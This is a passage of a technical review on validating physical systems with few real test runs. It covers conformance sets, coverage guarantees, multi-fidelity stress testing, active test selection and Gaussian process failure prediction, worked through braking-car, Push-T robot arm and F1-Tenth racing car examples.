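If a design changes and there are no new measurements yet, Lützow, Urbano and their co-workers suggest using engineering judgement to widen the set, but they give no statistical guarantee for the result. In their experiment, the updated torque interval was 2.7 times as wide as the original, so widening the original by 50% would have fallen well short.

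They also prove that conformant models of separate components remain conformant when connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. A supplier could therefore measure the disturbance set of a brake before the rest of the car exists. However, the connected models usually give a wider prediction than a single model fitted to the whole system.

### Conditions that nobody recorded

The definition of conformance covers every possible test case, but engineers can check it only on recorded runs. Lützow and Althoff say that such a check does not prove conformance in general. For example, the first eight brake runs could not have revealed the effect of the new controller setting in the ninth.

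The same can happen without any change to the machine. Suppose the validator ran the four braking tests from speeds below 12 m/s, and that the tyres slide in stops from above 16 m/s and the deceleration falls to 4 m/s². From 17 m/s, the worst deceleration in the measured set gives a stopping distance of 24.5 m, which is a comfortable pass, but the real car needs 36 m. Every speed from 16 to 18.8 m/s is a hidden failure, and further tests below 12 m/s would never reveal these failures.

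For unseen cases that resemble the recorded ones, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff give a guarantee. If engineers determine d lengths from n recorded runs, the probability that the model is conformant for a new run is, on average, at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

The braking car example shows where such a formula comes from. Its interval runs from the smallest of four measured errors to the largest. If a fifth stop comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the five. It lies outside the interval only if it ranks first or last, so the interval contains it with probability 3/5, or 60%. Here d = 2, because the validator determined both the centre and the half-width from the data, and the formula also gives 60%. Twenty stops would raise the figure to 90.5%, and thirty to 93.5%.

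Models with more unknown lengths need more data. For a pendulum model with five, 500 runs give at least 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%. Raising coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. In the brake study, six runs and six interval widths would guarantee an average coverage of only 14%, even without counting the six parameters fitted to the same runs. The team acknowledges that a useful guarantee would require many more tests.

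In a test on data from a KUKA industrial robot, coverage was slightly higher than the formula's figure. For 200 recorded extracts and seven lengths, the formula gives 96.5% coverage, and the trace-conformant models reproduced about 98% of new extracts. But each extract lasted only half a second, and the new ones came from the same 34 recorded movements, so the test did not cover unfamiliar movements.

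The guarantee assumes that the recorded runs and the new run are independent random draws from the same conditions. It does not apply when those conditions change, for example when a car tested only at low speed drives faster. If engineers choose the test cases for a special purpose, such as exposing failures, the guarantee holds only for future cases chosen in the same way.

Even a valid coverage figure doesn't show which runs lie outside the disturbance set. If the set covers 95% of runs and the machine fails in 1%, all the failures could be in the uncovered 5%. This is quite plausible, because an unusually large model error can both put a run outside the set and make it fail.

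## Choosing the few real runs

A validator can use a real run to confirm a failure that the simulator predicts, to probe a scenario that it predicts to be safe, or to measure the simulator's error where a failure would do little damage. In the braking example, with the obstacle 30 m ahead, one run of each kind might give these results:

| Purpose | Speed (m/s) | Simulated stop (m) | Real stop (m) | What the validator learns |
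|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 25 | 39 | 52 | The predicted failure is real |
| Probe | 20 | 25 | 33 | The simulator hid a failure |
| Measure | 10 | 6.3 | 8.3 | The real stop is a third longer |

The run at 25 m/s gives engineers a failure to study, but it may wreck the car. Only the run at 20 m/s directly tests for a hidden failure.

The run at 10 m/s is safe, and it shows that the car decelerates at 6 m/s² instead of 8. If that holds at every speed, the validator can calculate the whole band of hidden failures without another run. The calculation is wrong if the tyres slide at higher speeds, as in the earlier example.

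Any real run measures the simulator's error if the validator records the whole rollout. Runs made for different purposes differ mainly in the test conditions the validator chooses, and that choice matters a great deal when only 20 or 30 runs are available.

### Confirming failures from a cheaper simulator

The obvious way to confirm a simulated failure is to replay it. An exact replay may pass, though, because the more accurate system needs slightly different disturbances to fail. Mark Koren, Ahmed Nassar and Mykel Kochenderfer address this problem with the backward algorithm in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*. They worked with two simulators, one cheap and one detailed, and no real vehicle. The procedure is as follows:

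1. Run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure, and record the run.
2. Start the detailed simulator 10 steps before the end of that run, and train an adversary to cause a failure from there.
3. When the adversary succeeds, move the starting point 4 steps earlier and continue training.
4. Repeat until the starting point reaches the beginning of the run.

Near the end of the recorded run, the car has almost reached the pedestrian, so a failure is easy to cause. Each earlier starting point adds only a few new decisions, because the adversary has already learned how to cause a failure from the later one. The adversary is also allowed to depart from the recording, so it can find a failure that is similar but not identical to the original.

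Some failures exist only in the imperfect simulator. The algorithm therefore limits the training at each starting point and moves back to an earlier one even if the adversary has not succeeded. After five moves in a row without success, it rejects the failure as spurious. Many rejections come early and take little time because the first runs last only a few steps.

Koren and colleagues tested a simple driving model that approaches a pedestrian crossing. They made the cheap simulator differ from the detailed one in four ways and counted simulation steps until the first failure:

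| What the cheap simulator simplified | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Cheap steps beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| Much simpler perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

In the first three cases, the method took more steps across the two simulators than a direct search did, so it saves time only if one simulator is much faster than the other. That condition is easy to meet when the slower one is an industrial simulator. On Nvidia's DriveSim, the algorithm took 4,060 steps to find a failure, which lasted 10 hours, or about 9 seconds per step.

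A validator cannot run the algorithm directly on a real car. The algorithm's 19,760 steps in the first case equal about 395 complete runs of 50 steps each. The algorithm also has to start runs partway through, and nobody can place a real car at speed one metre from a pedestrian. A validator can still use the algorithm to decide which failures from the imperfect simulator to test in a real run.

The second case, which represents a difference in dynamics, is also a mild test. It rounds the state but keeps the same equations, whereas a real car's motion may follow equations that the simulator lacks.

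Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the detailed simulator may contain failures with no close counterpart in the less detailed one, and that starting from the latter's failures could make these harder to find. Later multi-fidelity methods combine simulators differently. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) applies Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to choose each test, to simulators that need different amounts of computation. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2025), Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues report that their method found ten times as many problems in data from autonomous vehicles as Monte Carlo or importance sampling did.

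### Probing scenarios predicted to be safe

In their 2024 method, Parashar and colleagues choose the first N₁ real runs from outside Z_risk, the set of scenarios that failed in simulation with or without noise. *Testing in Sim and Real*, a summary on Parashar's website, calls the region outside Z_risk "our testbed for failures in real system".

This region may have an awkward shape, which makes it hard to sample. Parashar and colleagues therefore train a normalizing flow, a neural network whose mapping can be reversed exactly. It maps each scenario z to a point w, so that the risky scenarios form one round Gaussian cloud and the others form a second cloud centred at μ₂. Sampling near μ₂ and reversing the map gives a scenario that is probably outside Z_risk.

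A radius r limits how far a sample may lie from μ₂. A smaller r makes a sample less likely to fall in Z_risk, but it also tends to exclude scenarios close to the boundary. In the braking example, all the hidden failures lie just below the simulator's limit of 21.9 m/s, so a small r could make the first runs miss them.

The method then favours scenarios whose simulated rollouts have high coverage, C, a measure of how much of the state space the system passes through. It samples w in proportion to

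exp(−max(0, C_th − C)) · p₂(w),

where p₂ is the density of the second cloud and C_th is a threshold. All scenarios with coverage above C_th receive the same preference, and those below it receive less. The sampler, Metropolis–Hastings, proposes random moves and accepts or rejects each one according to this formula.

Finally, k-means clustering divides the sampled scenarios into N₁ groups of nearby scenarios. The validator runs the real machine on the scenario nearest the centre of each group, which spreads the runs out. N₁ was 10 for the robot arm, out of 20 runs in total, and 20 for the racing car, out of 30.

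With only two scenario variables, a validator could do much of this without a neural network. The simulator had already run a grid of 900 scenarios, so the validator could list the grid points outside Z_risk, discard those with low coverage and cluster the rest. The flow is more useful when there are too many variables for a grid.

After the first runs, a Gaussian process predicts the risk of every scenario. The method divides the region that it predicts to be safe into clusters and takes their centres as candidates. For each candidate, it finds the distance to the nearest scenario already tried, and it runs the candidate for which this distance is greatest:

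z_next = the centre c that maximises min_q ‖c − q‖²,

where q ranges over the scenarios tried so far. The validator refits the predictor after each run and chooses again.

Suppose a small r confines the car's first three runs to speeds between 10 and 18 m/s. Clustering places them at about 11.3, 14.0 and 16.7 m/s, and the car passes each time. If the predictor still predicts that every speed up to 21.9 m/s is safe, four clusters give candidates at 11.5, 14.5, 17.4 and 20.4 m/s. The last is 3.7 m/s from the nearest earlier run and the others are less than 1 m/s away, so the rule picks 20.4 m/s. At that speed the real car needs 34.7 m to stop, so the validator has found a hidden failure.

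This farthest-point rule needs no estimate of the simulator's error, but it ignores much of the information in the predictions. With a threshold of 0.3, it treats scenarios with predicted risks of 0.01 and 0.29 as equally safe, although the second seems far more likely to fail. It also measures distance in the raw variables, so changing one variable's units can change which scenarios it selects.

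### Whether simulated coverage is a good guide

Parashar and colleagues argue that a run covering more of the state space gives unseen failures more chances to appear. This is reasonable if the simulator's errors are scattered across the state space. But coverage is estimated with the same faulty simulator, so a run that covers a lot in simulation may cover little in reality, or the reverse.

The robot arm is a favourable case for choosing runs by coverage. Coverage here is the variance of the T-block's position during the simulated run, in a workspace scaled to a 1-by-1 square, and the threshold is 0.15. A block that spends half the run at each of two points reaches this threshold only if the points are at least 0.77 apart. A block that moves in a straight line at a steady speed has to travel 1.34, nearly the full diagonal. High coverage therefore selects long pushes, which are likely to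 take the arm to the edge of its reach. The simulator does not model that limit, but its rollouts still lead the validator towards it.

For the racing car, coverage depends on the steering angle, but the simulator's main error is that it leaves out tyre slip. In the bicycle model, sideways acceleration is v² tan δ / L, so a steering angle of 0.4 radians at 3 m/s produces about the same sideways acceleration as 0.105 radians at 6 m/s. The two runs place similar sideways demands on the tyres, but the slower one has almost four times the coverage. A measure based on sideways acceleration would be a better guide to slip, but the validator would have to suspect slip already to choose it.

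The published formulas also leave the strength of the preference unclear. For the T-block, a rollout with no coverage still has a weight of e^(−0.15), or 86% of the full weight, so the sampler barely favors rollouts with more coverage. The final collection is described as including only scenarios above the threshold, which suggests that a hard cutoff does most of the selection. For the car, the formula uses the largest steering angle and the threshold is 1.0 radian, but the steering limit is 0.8, so no run within the limit could qualify. The text calls the measure a "range", and a range from full left to full right could reach 1.6 radians, which would fit the threshold better.

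The coverage search would miss a hidden failure in a short, easy run. The farthest-point runs do not use coverage, so they could still find it.

Parashar and colleagues compared their finished predictor with one trained only on simulation, but not with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen real runs. Their results therefore cannot separate the benefit of choosing runs well from the benefit of having any real runs.

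Evidence that active choice helps comes from a related problem, measuring how well a robot performs across many conditions. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that active testing needed at least 20–40% fewer trials than random testing. That would save four to eight runs from a budget of 20, but measuring performance accurately is a different goal from finding hidden failures.

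*Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for the work of setting up each test. It scores a test by its expected information gain divided by 1 + λ·c, where c is the effort of switching to a new task and λ sets how much that effort counts. The expected gain is high where several plausible versions of the predictor disagree. With λ = 1, a test with a gain of 0.8 and a switching effort of 3 scores 0.2, so it ranks below a test with a gain of 0.5 that needs no switch. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) chooses tests using a related criterion, mutual information.

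Anwar and colleagues run each chosen test three times, whereas the farthest-point rule uses one run per test. If a scenario fails a third of the time, running it three times instead of once reduces the chance of missing the failure from 67% to 30%. But a validator with 20 runs could then test only six or seven scenarios. Repeats make most sense where the first run passed narrowly.

### Measuring the error where a run is least dangerous

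Some tests are too dangerous to run wherever a failure might be hidden. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) studied a car performing J-turns, in which it reverses at speed, spins 180 degrees and drives away forwards. A failed attempt can roll the car over.

The controller, G-Maneuver, reportedly succeeded in 90.11% of runs under the conditions it was developed in. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran it 1,152 times in the driving simulator CARLA, varying the weather, starting conditions and switching points between phases of the manoeuvre. They accepted a run if the car turned between 170 and 190 degrees and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end. Only 16.9% of the runs met these criteria.

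They then used the simulator to choose where a real attempt should stay well within the car's physical limits. A Mini Cooper S fitted with actuators made two J-turns in an open parking lot at about 6 m/s. The results, beside the averages for accepted simulated runs, were:

| Quantity | Real run 1 | Real run 2 | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak lateral acceleration (m/s²) | 1.55 | 4.88 | 17.03 |
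| Peak yaw rate (°/s) | 40.0 | 127.8 | 150.0 |
| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.246° |

Both real runs met the heading requirement, the second by less than a degree. The simulated peak lateral acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real value, while the simulated roll was only about a tenth of the real roll. A car that accelerates harder sideways should lean more, so the two errors are inconsistent. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

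The comparison is complicated by a difference in speed. The real car peaked at 5.6 m/s, against 12.8 m/s in simulated runs under the development conditions. On the same curve, that difference alone would multiply the lateral acceleration by 5.2. The simulated figure is still too high, because tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.9 can provide at most about 8.8 m/s² of lateral acceleration on a flat road, roughly half of what the simulator produced. A validator could have found that error by calculation, but finding the error in roll required a real measurement.

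Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that heading, sideslip and speed-adjusted yaw rate carry over from simulation to the real car, while forces and roll do not. Sideslip is the angle between where the car points and where it is going. Its peak was about 85 degrees in simulation and 87.6 on the real car, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The real car had no sideslip sensor, so they calculated the angle from the heading by assuming that the direction of travel stayed almost constant. Under that assumption, any car that turns through 180 degrees has a peak sideslip near 90, regardless of how its tyres behave.

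The "safe zone" was safe only in the sense that a failed turn at low speed was unlikely to hurt anyone. At 6 m/s, even with the best switching point, only 43.8% of runs passed in the simulator. Excluding the runs that began half a second after the simulator placed the car, all of which failed, raises the figure to 58%.

Two gentle runs were enough to expose a serious fault in the simulator. The fault affects roll, which helps define the car's physical limits, so the validator should correct it before using the simulator to choose a faster test. Runs at 6 m/s also don't show how large the simulator's errors are at 14 m/s, and Chandra Shekar and colleagues recommend adding real trials where the simulator accepted few runs.

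### Letting the cause of a failure guide the next run

A risk score measures how badly a run went but not why. Two T-block runs might both score 0.6, one because the arm reached a joint limit and the other because the policy pushed the wrong side of the block. The first failure suggests testing other starting positions that need a long reach, while the second suggests testing positions that were rare in the policy's training data.

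Parashar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, build the cause into the search. After each run, an expert assesses what went wrong, and this expert may be a person or a large language model. Deep Paper, a website that summarises research papers, describes the design as a loop:

1. Run one scenario.
2. The expert gives it a score for each type of failure, such as reaching a joint limit or missing the target.
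3. A Gaussian process learns to predict these scores for scenarios that nobody has tried.
4. The method picks the scenario that it expects to add most to the variety of failures found, both in their conditions and in their severity.

The 2024 method's farthest-point rule uses the next real run to test a scenario predicted to be safe, while the newer loop looks for more failures of different kinds. The loop can still uncover hidden failures, because the expert judges the real run and can recognise a cause that the simulator leaves out.

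According to the project page, the 2025 team found that some failures on the UR3E arm were due to joint limits and others to gaps in the policy's training data. They used one failure to repair the policy by giving it better examples. According to Deep Paper, testing also revealed a third type, due to the arm's workspace limit, that the team had not listed beforehand.

They also tested YOLO, a neural network that detects objects in images, in CARLA, where it missed objects because of poor light, long distance or both. Deep Paper reports that GPT-3.5 acted as the expert here, using lists of objects and captions instead of the scene itself. In simulated pushing tests, a standard rule that picks the test with the highest plausible risk kept choosing tests in one small area, while the new method spread its tests along the edge of the failure region.

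The expert's judgement becomes a new source of error. If someone blames a joint limit for a failure that the policy caused, the next few runs may go to the wrong part of the scenario space, leaving few runs to correct the mistake. A language model that reads only a log is further limited because it cannot identify a cause that the log does not record.

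## Predicting real failures with a Gaussian process: two robot experiments

Twenty or thirty real runs leave almost every scenario untested, so the validator has to estimate the risk of the rest. Parashar and colleagues do this with Gaussian process regression, which uses the risks measured in some scenarios to predict the risk of any other. It also gives a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain each prediction is.

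### How Gaussian process regression works

Most regression methods start from a formula, such as a straight line, and adjust its coefficients to fit the data. Gaussian process regression starts instead from an assumption about how closely the risks of two scenarios are related. Broderick (2026) gives the usual definition in a tutorial: a Gaussian process is a set of random variables such that, whichever finitely many of them one picks, their joint distribution is Gaussian. Here the random variables are the unknown risks, one for each scenario. Before any run, they all have the same mean m, and a function called the kernel gives the covariance between any two of them. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

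k(z, z′) = s² exp(−(z − z′)²/(2ℓ²)).

The parameter s is the standard deviation of the risks around m. The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation between the risks of two scenarios falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 for scenarios ℓ apart and 0.01 for scenarios 3ℓ apart.

Suppose the validator has made n runs and measured the risks r = (r_1, …, r_n). Let K be the n × n matrix of covariances between those runs, k* the list of their covariances with a new scenario z, and σ² the variance of the measurement errors. The prediction for z is then Gaussian, with

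mean μ(z) = m + k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (r − m)

variance v(z) = s² − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*.

The mean is m plus a weighted sum of the differences between the measured risks and m, and nearby runs usually have the most weight. The variance is close to s² far from all runs and shrinks near them. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* explains that this calculation is exact when the measurement errors are Gaussian.

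In two real tests, the braking car stops in 8.3 m from 10 m/s and in 33.3 m from 20 m/s. With m = 25 m, s = 15 m, ℓ = 5 m/s and no measurement error, the formulas predict a stopping distance of 27.2 m from 17 m/s, with a standard deviation of 7.2 m. The true distance is 24.1 m, so the prediction is reasonable. A validator who looks only at the mean would call this speed safe because 30 m is available, but the predicted mean and standard deviation together give a 35% chance that the car needs more than that.

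Far from the data, the prediction returns to m. For 30 m/s, the formulas give 26.5 m, although the real car would need 75 m. If the validator had set m to 35 m instead of 25 m, the prediction would be about 35 m and the verdict would change to failure. The standard deviation of 14.9 m does show that the data provide almost no information about this speed.

The method suits small data sets because it has few settings to estimate. With two scenario variables, there are typically five: a length scale for each variable, s, σ and m. The usual way to choose them is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the model assigned to the measured risks before seeing them:

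log p(r | Z) = −½ (r − m)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (r − m) − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Gaussian Process Inference* describes this as a combination of model fit and model complexity. The fit term improves as the model fits the data more closely, and the complexity term penalises models that could have fitted almost any data, such as one with a very short length scale.

Large data sets are harder to handle because the computing time grows with the cube of n. Thirty runs need on the order of 27,000 operations. The 90,000 simulated runs in the earlier example of a full search over noise levels would need about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations and a matrix with 8.1 billion entries.

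### Pooling simulated and real risks

Parashar and colleagues train their predictor on the real runs and on M simulated scenarios from Z_risk, the set of scenarios that failed in simulation with or without noise. The simulated data therefore mainly indicate where to expect failures, so evidence of safety has to come from the real runs.

Suppose the validator of the braking car has made real runs at 11.3, 14.0 and 16.7 m/s, as in the example of the farthest-point rule, and the car stopped in 10.6, 16.3 and 23.2 m. The predictor also uses simulated failures at 22, 26 and 30 m/s, with stopping distances of 30.3, 42.3 and 56.3 m. These distances are too short, but they prevent the predictor from predicting that 30 m/s is safe.

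This example uses straight lines between neighbouring points instead of a Gaussian process. The predicted distance passes 30 m at 21.8 m/s, so the predictor misses nearly all the hidden failures, which start at 19.0 m/s. The next real run, at 20.4 m/s, gives a distance of 34.7 m. Adding this point lowers the predicted limit to 18.9 m/s, which is 0.1 m/s below the true value.

With the new point, the pooled data also seem to show that stopping distance falls as the car goes faster. The car needed 34.7 m to stop from 20.4 m/s in the real run, but only 30.3 m from 22 m/s in the simulator. This happens because the predictor treats simulated risks as real measurements, without correcting them.

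Here the mistake does no harm, since both speeds count as failures. It matters more when the simulator is too pessimistic. Suppose the simulator used a deceleration of 5 m/s² and predicted a stopping distance of 32.4 m from 18 m/s, while the real car stops in 27.0 m. If the predictor has one real and one simulated result at this speed and treats them as equally accurate, it predicts roughly their average, 29.7 m, which is a pass. A second simulated result at almost the same speed raises the average to about 30.6 m, which is a failure. Simulated runs are easy to produce, so they can easily outweigh a real one. Parashar and colleagues do not give M, and their formulas contain no term that gives simulated results less weight.

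They choose the settings of the Gaussian process, which they call θ, by maximising a sum of two marginal likelihoods:

log p_θ(R_1 | Z_1) + log p_θ(R_2 | Z_2),

where the subscript 1 stands for the real data and 2 for the simulated data. This differs from the marginal likelihood of all the data together. For the combined data, the covariance matrix has four blocks:

| | Real runs | Simulated runs |
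|---|---|---|
| **Real runs** | K_11 + σ²I | K_12 |
| **Simulated runs** | K_21 | K_22 + σ²I |

The sum equals the joint likelihood only if K_12 and K_21 are zero, meaning that a real result carries no information about a simulated result in the same scenario. Choosing the predictor's settings with this sum therefore ignores the correlation between simulation and reality, even though the whole method depends on it.

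The training therefore cannot detect disagreement between the two sets. Suppose a starting position has a simulated risk of 0.8 and a real risk of 0.2, with m = 0.5, s = 0.4 and σ = 0.05. Each value is only 0.7 standard deviations from the mean, so neither stands out in the sum. But the difference between them is more than eight times the standard deviation expected from measurement error, so the joint likelihood would be extremely low, and training on it would raise σ. A shorter length scale would not help, because both values belong to the same starting position.

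Splitting the likelihood also has an advantage, because disagreement between the simulator and the real machine cannot inflate σ and make the real runs look noisier than they are. (The simulated data still influence σ, since both sets share the same settings.) But the predictor still combines both sets. If each set is smooth by itself, training may settle on a long length scale and a small σ, and the predicted curve may then swing sharply where the sets disagree. The method limits these conflicts by taking the first real runs from outside Z_risk, though conflicts can still arise along the boundary, where accuracy matters most.

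Each later run adds a result to the data, and training starts again. Parashar and colleagues describe this as solving the same problem, but their formula for it is a single likelihood over all the data. Each experiment has ten later runs, so retraining takes little time.

A scenario is classified as "not fail" if its predicted mean is below the threshold. The standard deviation affects neither this classification nor the choice of the next run. A more cautious rule would be to classify a scenario as "not fail" only if its probability of failure were below, say, 5%. Under that rule, the scenario with the car at 17 m/s, which has a mean of 27.2 m and a standard deviation of 7.2 m, would remain unclassified until there was another run in a similar scenario.

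### The two set-ups

Parashar and colleagues tested the predictor on the robot arm and the racing car described at the start. The main settings were:

| Setting | Push-T (robot arm) | F1-Tenth (racing car) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario variables | Block's starting x and y, each from 100 to 500 | Path width from 0.5 to 4.5, reference speed from 0.5 to 6.5 |
| Simulated scenarios per noise level | 900 | 900 |
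| Variance of motion noise, σ₁ | 0.00002 to 0.02 | 0.0001 to 1 |
| Variance of measurement noise, σ₂ | 0.000007 to 0.007 | 0.00001 to 0.001 |
| Real runs, initial and later | 10 + 10 | 20 + 10 |
| Risk R | 1 − greatest overlap score γ | 20 × mean error + maximum error + 10 × smallest distance to the goal |
| Failure threshold | 0.3 | 11.5 |
| Missing from the simulator | The arm and its workspace limits | Sideways tyre slip |

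In the Push-T experiment, the UR3E arm pushes the block with a 3D-printed cylinder held in its gripper. The diffusion policy outputs the cylinder's next position, and the MoveIt software package moves the arm there. The block always starts at the same angle as the target, so only its starting position varies. In the simulator the cylinder moves freely in a plane, so on the real robot the policy can output a position that the arm cannot reach.

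The paper does not give units for the noise, so it is unclear how much the noise disturbs the simulated block. The largest variance, 0.02, is a standard deviation of 0.14 per step. If the noise is in the same units as the starting positions, which span a range of 400, it barely moves the block, and Z_noise probably adds few scenarios. If the simulator scales positions to run from 0 to 1, a single step could move the block by a seventh of the workspace, and few runs would succeed. The first case seems more likely because the paper mentions such scaling only for its coverage measure.

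The racing car uses a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a controller that weighs deviations from the intended motion against the effort of correcting them. The car can steer by up to 0.8 radians and accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². The bicycle model matches the car well at low speed, but Parashar and colleagues did not know the speed at which tyre slip begins to matter. Their largest motion noise had a variance of 1, which, if the state is in metres and radians, shifts the car by about a metre and turns it by about 57 degrees at every step.

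The car's risk function depends mostly on the average error and the distance to the goal. A run with a mean error of 0.3 m, a maximum error of 0.5 m and a closest approach of 0.5 m to the goal scores 11.5. The function is lenient on gentle paths. On the narrowest one, a car that ignored the curves and drove straight down the middle to the goal would score at most about 7 and pass.

Before training, they passed the car's risk through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes values into the range 0 to 1 and moves the threshold to 0.5. Otherwise, a few disastrous runs with very high scores could dominate the Gaussian process's fit. After the change, all disastrous runs have a risk close to 1, and most of the remaining variation lies near the threshold.

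### Results on 20 random tests each

After the search, Parashar and colleagues ran each robot in 20 more scenarios, drawn at random. They compared the pooled predictor with a Gaussian process trained only on simulation. The tests brought the total number of real runs to 40 for the arm and 50 for the car.

The paper gives percentages without counts, so all counts in the table are reconstructed. For Push-T, only 9 failures and 11 safe runs fit the percentages. For F1-Tenth, 11 failures and 9 safe runs fit, but so do 14 and 6, because 4 of 11 and 5 of 14 both round to 36%. The table uses the first pair. Its last column gives exact 95% confidence intervals for the pooled predictor.

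| Real outcome | Correct, simulation only | Correct, pooled | 95% interval, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, fail | 11% (1 of 9) | 89% (8 of 9) | 52–99.7% |
| Push-T, not fail | 91% (10 of 11) | 82% (9 of 11) | 48–98% |
| F1-Tenth, fail | 36% (4 of 11) | 100% (11 of 11) | 71.5–100% |
| F1-Tenth, not fail | 100% (9 of 9) | 100% (9 of 9) | 66–100% |

Parashar and colleagues report discovering failures with an accuracy of 89% in the Push-T experiment and 100% in the F1-Tenth experiment. These figures are the shares of failing test runs that the predictor had marked as failures. They do not measure what share of all failure regions the search found, and they leave out mistakes on safe scenarios. Counting both failing and safe scenarios, the pooled predictor was right in 17 of the 20 Push-T tests and all 20 F1-Tenth tests.

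The intervals are wide. With 8 of 9 failures detected, the true detection rate for Push-T could be little better than a coin toss. Even the perfect score on the car is compatible with missing more than a quarter of its failures. (If there were 14 failures instead of 11, the lower limit would be 77%.)

The evidence that the pooled predictor improves on the simulation-only predictor is much stronger than the evidence for how large the improvement is. Both were tested on the same scenarios, so their results can be compared run by run. On Push-T, the pooled predictor caught at least seven failures that the simulation-only predictor missed, and missed at most one that the simulation-only predictor caught. If the two were equally good at detecting failures, a split this uneven would occur less than 4% of the time. On F1-Tenth, the split was at least seven to none, which would occur less than 2%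 of the time under the same assumption.

On Push-T, however, the simulation-only predictor was a weak baseline. It predicted failure in 1 of the 9 scenarios where the arm failed and 1 of the 11 where the arm succeeded. It was right in 11 of 20 cases, the same as always predicting success.

The pooled predictor detected failures better but raised two false alarms on Push-T instead of one. A difference of one run could easily be chance, but the Gaussian process's smooth kernel may also have contributed. An arm that reaches the limit of its workspace can fail abruptly, and a smooth kernel turns that abrupt change into a slope. If the predicted risk rises in a straight line from 0.1 at a safe start to 1 at a failed one, it crosses the threshold of 0.3 after only 22% of the distance. The predictor would then mark most of the gap as unsafe, wherever the real boundary lies.

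For an operator, the most important number may be how often a "safe" prediction is wrong. On Push-T, the pooled predictor classified ten of the test scenarios as safe, and one of them failed. The exact confidence interval for this error rate is 0.3% to 44.5%. The simulation-only predictor classified 18 scenarios as safe, and eight of them failed.

The maps of predicted risk are consistent with what the simulators leave out. For the car, both predictors show failures at high speeds on wide paths, but in the pooled one they begin at a much lower speed. For the arm, Parashar and colleagues attribute most of the additional failures to the workspace limits. Engineers could have predicted many of these without a real run by adding the arm's geometry to the simulator. The method is meant to find omissions that nobody has thought of, but neither experiment contained one, because the researchers already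 knew that the simulator had no arm and that the car slips at speed.

### The missing comparisons

The tests show that a predictor with real data beats one without, but not which part of the method is responsible. Parashar and colleagues report no results without noise injection, so the noisy simulations may have contributed a lot or nothing. They also report no results for a predictor trained only on the real runs, which would show what the simulated failures add.

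The most important missing comparison is with a predictor trained on the same number of randomly chosen real runs. In both experiments, about half of the random test scenarios failed. If the failure rate for Push-T is 45%, as in the tests, 20 random runs would contain nine failures on average, and the chance of fewer than three failures is about one in a thousand. A validator could train a Gaussian process on those runs without a coverage measure, a normalizing flow or clustering.

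For the car, an even simpler comparison is a binary search over speed. If failure becomes more likely as speed rises, the validator can pick a path width and run the car at the middle of the speed range, then try the middle of the upper half after a pass or of the lower half after a failure. Five runs locate the speed at which failures begin to within 0.19 m/s, about the spacing of the simulated grid, so thirty runs would cover six path widths. This method needs no simulator, but it would not work if that speed varied from run to run or if some slow runs were also unsafe.

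In an earlier version of the work, the workshop abstract *Failure Prediction from Few Expert Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) present only the T-block experiment and call their results preliminary. The project page for the full paper describes the paper's two experiments and gives no further comparisons.

Both experiments also have only two scenario variables, which favours a Gaussian process. When 20 runs are spread evenly over two variables, neighbouring runs are about 22% of each variable's range apart, so most scenarios are close to a tested one. With six variables, the spacing grows to about 61% of the range, and most predictions would depend on the prior mean or the simulator.

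*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, which uses the 2024 method as a baseline, reports a similar problem with a different Gaussian process method. That method's performance degraded on driving scenarios described by 384 numbers each, with a budget of 170 tests. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of scaling Gaussian processes. The number of variables is a more plausible reason than computing time, because 170 tests in 384 dimensions leave nearly every scenario far from any data but need only about five million operations.

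## Correcting a biased simulator with paired results

Parashar and colleagues trained their 2024 predictor on simulated and real risks as if both came from the same system. A validator can instead run the same scenarios in the simulator and on the real system, then fit a model to the difference in risk. The simulator then shows roughly how risk varies across scenarios, and the real runs are used to correct its estimates.

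In the braking example, the simulator predicts that the car will stop from 20 m/s in 25.0 m, but the real car needs 33.3 m, an error of 8.3 m. If the validator adds 8.3 m to every simulated distance, the estimated safe limit drops from 21.9 to 18.6 m/s, close to the true limit of 19.0 m/s. With this correction from one real run, the validator finds all the failures the simulator missed, but also gets a few false alarms between 18.6 and 19.0 m/s.

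The correction also removes the conflict in the pooled data, where the car seemed to need less distance to stop from 22 m/s than from 20.4 m/s. Adding 8.3 m to the simulated result for 22 m/s gives 38.6 m, so stopping distance rises with speed again.

A constant correction works well here because the pair lies close to the limit. Pairs at other speeds give worse results:

| Speed of the pair (m/s) | Simulated stop (m) | Real stop (m) | Correction (m) | Estimated limit (m/s) |
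|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 21.1 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 18.6 |
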